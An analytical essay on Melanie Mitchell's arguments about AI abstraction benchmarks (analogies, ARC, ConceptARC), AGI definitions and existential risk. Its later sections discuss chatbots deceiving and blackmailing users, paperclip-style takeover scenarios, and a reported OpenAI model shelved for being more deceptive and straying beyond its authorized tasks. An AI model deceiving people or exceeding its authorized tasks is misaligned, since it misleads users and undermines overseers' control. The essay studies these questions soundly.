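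Lewis and Mitchell's best evidence came from the digit matrices, which don't require counting through an alphabet. When they moved the blank cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, so it had not misread the grid. But replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy, which was 79%, compared with 70% for people. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 was only imitating familiar material.

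The human advantage also shrank as the letter puzzles got harder. With three complications at once, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%. In a third test, people and GPT-4 chose which of two stories was analogous to a given one. GPT-4 was right on all 18 items when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. Eighteen items are too few to measure the effect of the order well.

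*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) also tested children aged seven to nine. Everyone attempted five simple puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the matching five in Greek letters, and five more in an invented list of keyboard symbols.

| Percent correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
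| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the familiar alphabet but worse with the unfamiliar one. Claude 3.5 named neighboring symbols about as well as neighboring letters, but its analogies were worse with symbols, which is further evidence against the counting explanation.

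Webb and colleagues showed that a model can fail an analogy test for reasons other than a lack of analogical ability. Mitchell and her colleagues showed that whatever ability the models had did not carry over to problems with changes that people barely noticed. But both of her group's studies made the models answer without first writing out any reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell cut off each letter-string answer at its closing bracket, and Stevenson and colleagues allowed only ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models generate. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write out its reasoning, its score rose but stayed well below people's. None of these studies included a reasoning model, so the dispute is about models from 2022 to 2024.

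### ARC and ConceptARC

The second line of experiments uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as what an object is, which of two groups is larger, and whether one shape lies inside another. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved 21% of a hidden set of puzzles.

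Mitchell's group objected that many ARC puzzles were hard even for people, and that solving one puzzle about counting did not show that a program understood counting. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an easier set of puzzles organized around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 test grids.

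Averaged over the concepts, people solved 91% of the items, the program that won the 2020 contest 51% and GPT-4 19%. The winning program searched for a sequence of operations that worked, choosing from 142 that its programmer had written by hand. GPT-4 had no such operations and had to read each grid as text, while people saw colored squares. Moskvichev and colleagues concluded that people could generalize concepts in ways that AI systems did not yet match.

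The gap on ARC itself closed within two years. In December 2024 Chollet and his colleagues tested o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 unpublished ARC puzzles. It solved 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. The best program in that year's ARC contest had reached about 54%, and people average 64% on a somewhat easier set. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". By September 2026 Mitchell's group had described ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, meaning leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Chollet and his colleagues have also made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and an interactive one, ARC-AGI-3.

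### Right answers from other rules

Mitchell did not dispute o3's score, but she and her colleagues asked what rules the models were using. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC to three reasoning models and had them state the rule along with the answer. Performance is a system's test score, and competence is the general ability the test is meant to reveal. The researchers classified each stated rule as intended by the puzzle's designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

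In one puzzle, each grid contains several colored objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. A human participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude Sonnet 4 gave much the same rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. Those numbers are arbitrary codes for the colors in the text version of the grids, so their order means nothing. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit even the examples.

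The last column of this table gives the share of correct answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule. The models' figures are for text puzzles on which they could use Python.

| Percent | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python | Unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 | about 27 |
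| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 | about 19 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested | about 7 |

The human score is lower than the 91% reported in 2023, although the data come from the same study. Solvers had three guesses per item in 2023, but Beger and colleagues counted only the first, for both people and models.

o3 did slightly better than people on text, but 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that the designers did not intend, compared with 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues checked whether the models had made up their stated rules afterwards, and found that the answer grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The human figure is less certain, because about 19% of the explanations for people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, people would be level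 with o3. That is unlikely, but the real gap may be smaller than the reported one.

The comparison also favors people because they saw colors, so color numbers could not have misled them. Beger and colleagues concede that people working from text might take the same shortcuts, but reply that others had used scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction. That is a fair answer to those who made the claim, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from the models.

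The scores on images understated what the models could do. o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the right rule and still draw the wrong grid. This result from Mitchell's own group supports the point Webb and colleagues had made about counting, that a failure in one step can hide an ability in another.

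### Five uses of one rule

A person who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than answer one question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test with five tasks for each ARC puzzle:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
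- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' term for when a model can define a concept but cannot apply it.

On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the three proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) solved 84 to 89% in the standard way. The five models tested passed all five tasks on far fewer puzzles, from 21% to 58%, with Gemini highest. The open model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score, 63%, but passed all five tasks about as often as Claude did (39% against 38%), so the standard score doesn't capture everything the five tasks test. On 50 new puzzles written by the researchers, the models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8% of the time.

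Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task. A solver that is right 90% of the time on each of five unrelated tasks will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts from their scores on the separate tasks, because the same puzzles tended to be easy or hard across tasks. Some tasks are also strict. A model fails the judging task if it gets even one of the five pairs wrong, and its program has to work on hundreds of grids.

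Beger and colleagues tried to separate a lack of understanding from unreliability. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every task. Giving it five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one kind of task five times did so in 20.2%. Variety finds more failures, as they say, but the difference is small. Most of the failures would have turned up if they had asked the same kind of question again. This suggests that the model's failures come more from slips than from knowing a rule in only one form.

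They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This is less damning than it sounds, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a right program. Each task also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its program, whereas a person who had just worked out the rule would remember it.

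The study's most serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the correct output grid, but they did not measure how many people could do all five tasks. One of those tasks is writing a program, which many people cannot do. The models also mostly ran at low effort, although Claude had a large thinking budget. A score of 1 to 8% is therefore evidence that the test is hard for these models at these settings, but not that people would do better.

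### Operations inside the models

Beger and Yi also worked with researchers at other institutions on a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026). The team built a program that generates puzzles for the 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with ten test grids. They tested only models with publicly available weights, partly so that others could repeat the work. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It was good at finding the center of things (83%) and poor at counting (33%) and at "same and different" (36%).

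The researchers then looked at the model's internal activations after it had read the examples. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, had similar activations even when the scenes and rules were quite different. In the middle layers, two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still about 72%. When they grouped puzzles by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", it fell to 64.5%.

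This is evidence of real abstraction, since "remove" means the same thing in many different scenes. The model seems to sort puzzles more by what to do than by the spatial idea involved, which may also explain why models' rules can differ from people's. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles. The OthelloGPT experiments went further, because researchers altered that model's activations and saw its moves change.

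### Refinement or a moving threshold?

In 2023 Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that if a system did well on a varied range of puzzles about a concept, that would be "strong evidence that the system has understood the concept in a generalizable way". Two years later o3 did at least as well as people on ConceptARC in text, and Mitchell's group replied that accuracy could overestimate competence. The group appears to have raised the standard it set in 2023.

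They have a partial defense, because their interest in rules came before o3. In the 2023 paper they had already warned about shortcuts, and they had asked people who solved a puzzle to explain their solution, promising to analyze the explanations later. Their study of rules also found such a shortcut. Gemini ranked colors by code number, which no accuracy score would have revealed. The study makes Mitchell's claim more specific by identifying what the models do differently. Later models could disprove that claim by stating the intended rules as often as people do.

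PotARCin is harder to defend on this point. It requires a perfect score across five tasks but doesn't show that people achieve one, so for now it raises the threshold more than it refines the claim. People and newer models at full effort could take the same test. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well on the physics calculations.

Mitchell's claim about abstraction has since narrowed. In 2023 her group wrote that AI systems had not yet captured the human ability to abstract and generalize concepts. The group's later results support the weaker claim that the models it tested do form abstractions, but apply them less reliably than their scores suggest and sometimes rely on features that people would ignore.

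## General intelligence and existential risk

ConceptARC and its successors each test one ability, but AI companies say they are aiming for general intelligence. In a March 2024 *Science* column, Mitchell argued that nobody had settled what the term meant, although governments and the largest technology companies were already making decisions based on it.

### A goal that kept changing

AI's founders wanted a machine that could do whatever a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted one of them, Marvin Minsky, as expecting within eight years a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". For decades afterward, researchers built programs that each did one thing. Mitchell explained in *Scientific American*'s "In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?" that the term "artificial general intelligence" became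 popular around 2000 among computer scientists frustrated by this narrow focus.

Mitchell (2024) wrote that researchers later narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks", having learned "the hard way" that chess is easier for a machine than folding laundry. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", where "most" leaves out jobs such as plumbing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI hide choices about values. OpenAI's definition, for example, excludes all unpaid work, including raising children.

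Mitchell also objects to treating intelligence as a quantity. Some AI researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which suggests that engineers can keep increasing it. She wrote that most cognitive scientists see it as a mixture of general and specialized abilities, most of them adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. But psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the idea of a single scale has some basis. The fear of advanced AI also does not depend on a single scale, because a system much better than people at hacking and persuasion would be dangerous even if no one could combine the two abilities into one number.

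In 2023, Microsoft researchers made the best-known early claim about AGI in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tried GPT-4 on a wide range of problems and concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI, though they admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Mitchell's puzzle about the marshmallow and the pudding was a variation on one of their most striking examples, and GPT-4's failure on it suggested that its success on the original did not reflect a general skill. In *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not revealed the model's architecture or training data. Without the data, outsiders could not tell how closely the problems resembled material GPT-4 had been trained on.

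In 2026 people began to claim that AGI had arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that the conclusion is "straightforward" once people make fair comparisons and avoid "anthropocentric biases". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported little agreement on what the chief executive's claim meant. Huang repeated the claim in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

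Choosing a test would not have settled the matter either, because scores could depend heavily on the testing software. On ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, but that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others.

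Mitchell answered such claims in June 2026, before Astra came out. She attributed the story that "true artificial intelligence has finally arrived" to company blog posts, breathless media and confident experts, and replied that the systems still fail in ways people do not. She had told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that people are not very general either, and that their generality comes more from their social surroundings than from individual intelligence. But if that is true of people, a model might also gain generality from tools, records and other agents. Mitchell was right that "AGI" has no agreed meaning, but this also weakens her own 2019 forecast, because no one can say how far away AGI is without first defining it.

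### Doing tasks and doing a job

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of work, and Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that predicting job losses from test scores is "almost like a fallacy". She uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's phrase "the tyranny of tasks" for dividing the world into separate things to test. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer also has to see how one piece of work affects another and adapt when circumstances change. In The Yale Review, she quoted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble professional work.

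Hinton based his 2016 advice about radiologists on a forecast that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. Mitchell grants that AI systems can now beat doctors on benchmarks of medical images, so Hinton was much closer to right about AI's ability to read images than about the need for radiologists.

Mitchell cited a newer forecast alongside his. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing all of a software engineer's work "end-to-end". The twelve months end in January 2027.

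Two reports from November 2026 help test her argument. One is from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The figure now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

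In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

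Epoch's result is good evidence for Mitchell, because similar benchmark scores hid a large difference in real work. METR's trend is harder to reconcile with her view. If it continued for another year, the time horizon would grow about tenfold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A person could hardly spend seven weeks on a software project without connecting tasks and changing plans, which Mitchell says a job requires. The trend may not last, and an employer would not be satisfied with work that succeeds half the time. Amodei will probably miss his date if "all" is taken literally, but we can't tell by how long from the distinction between tasks and jobs.

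### Would a superintelligent machine misunderstand people?

Mitchell's argument about extinction goes back to her 2019 *New York Times* essay, *We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* She was answering the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had warned in his book *Human Compatible* that a powerful machine might pursue a badly specified goal with disastrous results. In the best-known version of this worry, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people ask a superintelligent machine to make paper clips and it turns everything on Earth into them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, imagined an AI that tries to fix climate change by designing a virus to kill most people. Mitchell's reply comes down to five steps:

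1. To outwit humanity, a machine would have to understand what people believe and want, and predict what they will do.
2. A machine with that understanding would have common sense about people.
3. Common sense includes knowing what someone means by an incomplete request.
4. The machine would therefore know that a request to fix the climate did not permit it to kill anyone.
5. So it would not kill anyone.

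The first four steps are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine can understand a goal without sharing it. Bostrom had already made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine might know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. Similarly, people know that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraception. In her 2024 column, Mitchell wrote that greater intelligence helps people to foresee the effects of their actions "and to modify those actions accordingly". But people change course because they care about the effects, and a swindler may use the same foresight to cheat someone.

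Her better defense is to deny that a mind's goals are separate from the rest of it. She wrote that human goals grow out of innate needs and social life and are not fixed targets to optimize. She quoted Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, as calling the idea of taking over the universe as a substep "entirely laughable for almost any human goal". Language models might fit this picture, since they learn what people mean and what people value from the same text. Whether they come to act on those values has to be tested by experiment. So far, they seldom take requests as literally as the paper-clip machine does, which supports her claim about common sense.

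Mitchell also doubts that a machine could quickly rewrite itself into a superintelligence. She thinks its intelligence would probably lack "seamless access" to its software, just as people cannot easily re-engineer their own brains. The comparison is weak, because a model can already read and edit the kind of code engineers use to train its successor. METR found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks relevant to AI research. Mitchell makes a stronger argument when she says that people became collectively more intelligent through schools, libraries and computers. If machines also depend on slow experiments and new hardware, they might improve steadily rather than suddenly.

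### The Munk Debate

Mitchell defended her position at a Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for it. They argued that machines might surpass people within years or decades, that some people would use them to do harm, and that nobody knew how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers.

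Mitchell's debate partner was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. She argued that extinction scenarios were speculative and distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. LeCun was more willing to grant that machines would eventually surpass people, but he expected engineers to build guardrails into the machines' goals and make them safe through gradual improvement, as they had done with jet engines. The two arguments fit together awkwardly, because guardrails are needed only if a highly capable machine might otherwise do serious harm, and Mitchell's argument from common sense was meant to show that it would not.

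Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. The organizers award victory to the side that gains support, so Mitchell and LeCun won by three points, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

### What AI researchers believe

That spring, Mitchell had also checked a claim, often repeated by people worried about AI, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group led by Grace, whom Mitchell later quoted against the paper-clip argument. According to Communications of the ACM, Mitchell found that only 162 people had answered that question, so "half" meant 81 of them. AI Impacts had invited 4,271 researchers, but only about 17% took part, and it asked only some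 of them that question.

A low response rate matters if worried researchers are more likely to reply. The wording also matters, because the question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and people who repeated the statistic usually left out the second part.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a larger survey, with 2,778 participants. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The larger sample addresses the complaint that the old figure rested on very few people, but not the complaint about the response rate, which was about 15%. The spread between questions shows that wording still affected the answers.

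Wording affected the forecasts about work much more. Taken together, the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but gave all occupations an even chance of becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Since the first question already covered every task, the 69-year gap suggests that many had no settled view, though they may share Mitchell's view that a job is more than its tasks. The survey shows that concern about extinction is common in the field, but it is a poor guide to how likely extinction is.

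### Deceptive chatbots and "normal" technology

Mitchell's later writing is mostly about how people describe AI. In July 2025 she wrote her last *Science* column on why chatbots mislead their users, and introduced it in her newsletter under the title *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*. She attributed the behavior to how companies train the models, not to any humanlike intention. In March 2026 she told Riley that it was wrong to call AI systems "devious" and "scheming", and that politicians were making policy around such language. She had objected in a similar spirit in *Magical Thinking on AI*, her September 2025 reply to Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist who wanted the United States and China to cooperate on controlling AI.

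Mitchell is right that a model can produce a lie without the motives of a human liar, but the lie can still deceive people, just as a chess program can win without any desire to. Safety depends on how often a model deceives people, how much damage it could do and whether training can stop the deception.

Mitchell prefers to think of a language model as a cultural technology, more like a library or the printing press than a person. In a book review for the TLS (2025), she pointed out that it would sound odd to say the Library of Congress knows more than any living person. In The Yale Review she connected this idea with the view of AI as a "normal technology", one that changes society greatly but over time, as earlier inventions did. She thinks the choice of metaphor affects the law. People who see AI as a tool may regulate it like medical devices or cars, while people who fear a rogue agent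 may want to limit the computing power companies use for training.

The comparison with a library fits a system that answers questions, but fits less well if the system also sends email or runs programs. Mitchell does think AI can cause harm. She told Riley that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot Eliza, had been right to worry about people trusting machines too much and "giving up control to them in very harmful ways". This is close to one of the fears she opposes, except that it involves people giving control to machines rather than machines taking it.

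Events in the autumn of 2026 supported both sides. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI made the attacks faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Its account roughly fits the view that AI is a normal technology, but that view stresses gradual change, and a rise within three months is quick.

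OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to reconcile with that view. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. If the model understood the limits it crossed, this is a small example of the gap in Mitchell's 2019 argument. The tests also caught the problem before release, as LeCun would hope.

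Neither event shows how likely extinction is. People were behind the cyberattacks, and OpenAI was able to withhold its model. Bengio and Tegmark worry about a system that people could no longer withhold or switch off. In her 2025 review, Mitchell called superintelligent AI "still imaginary", and no public model of 2026 has come close to outwitting humanity as a whole.
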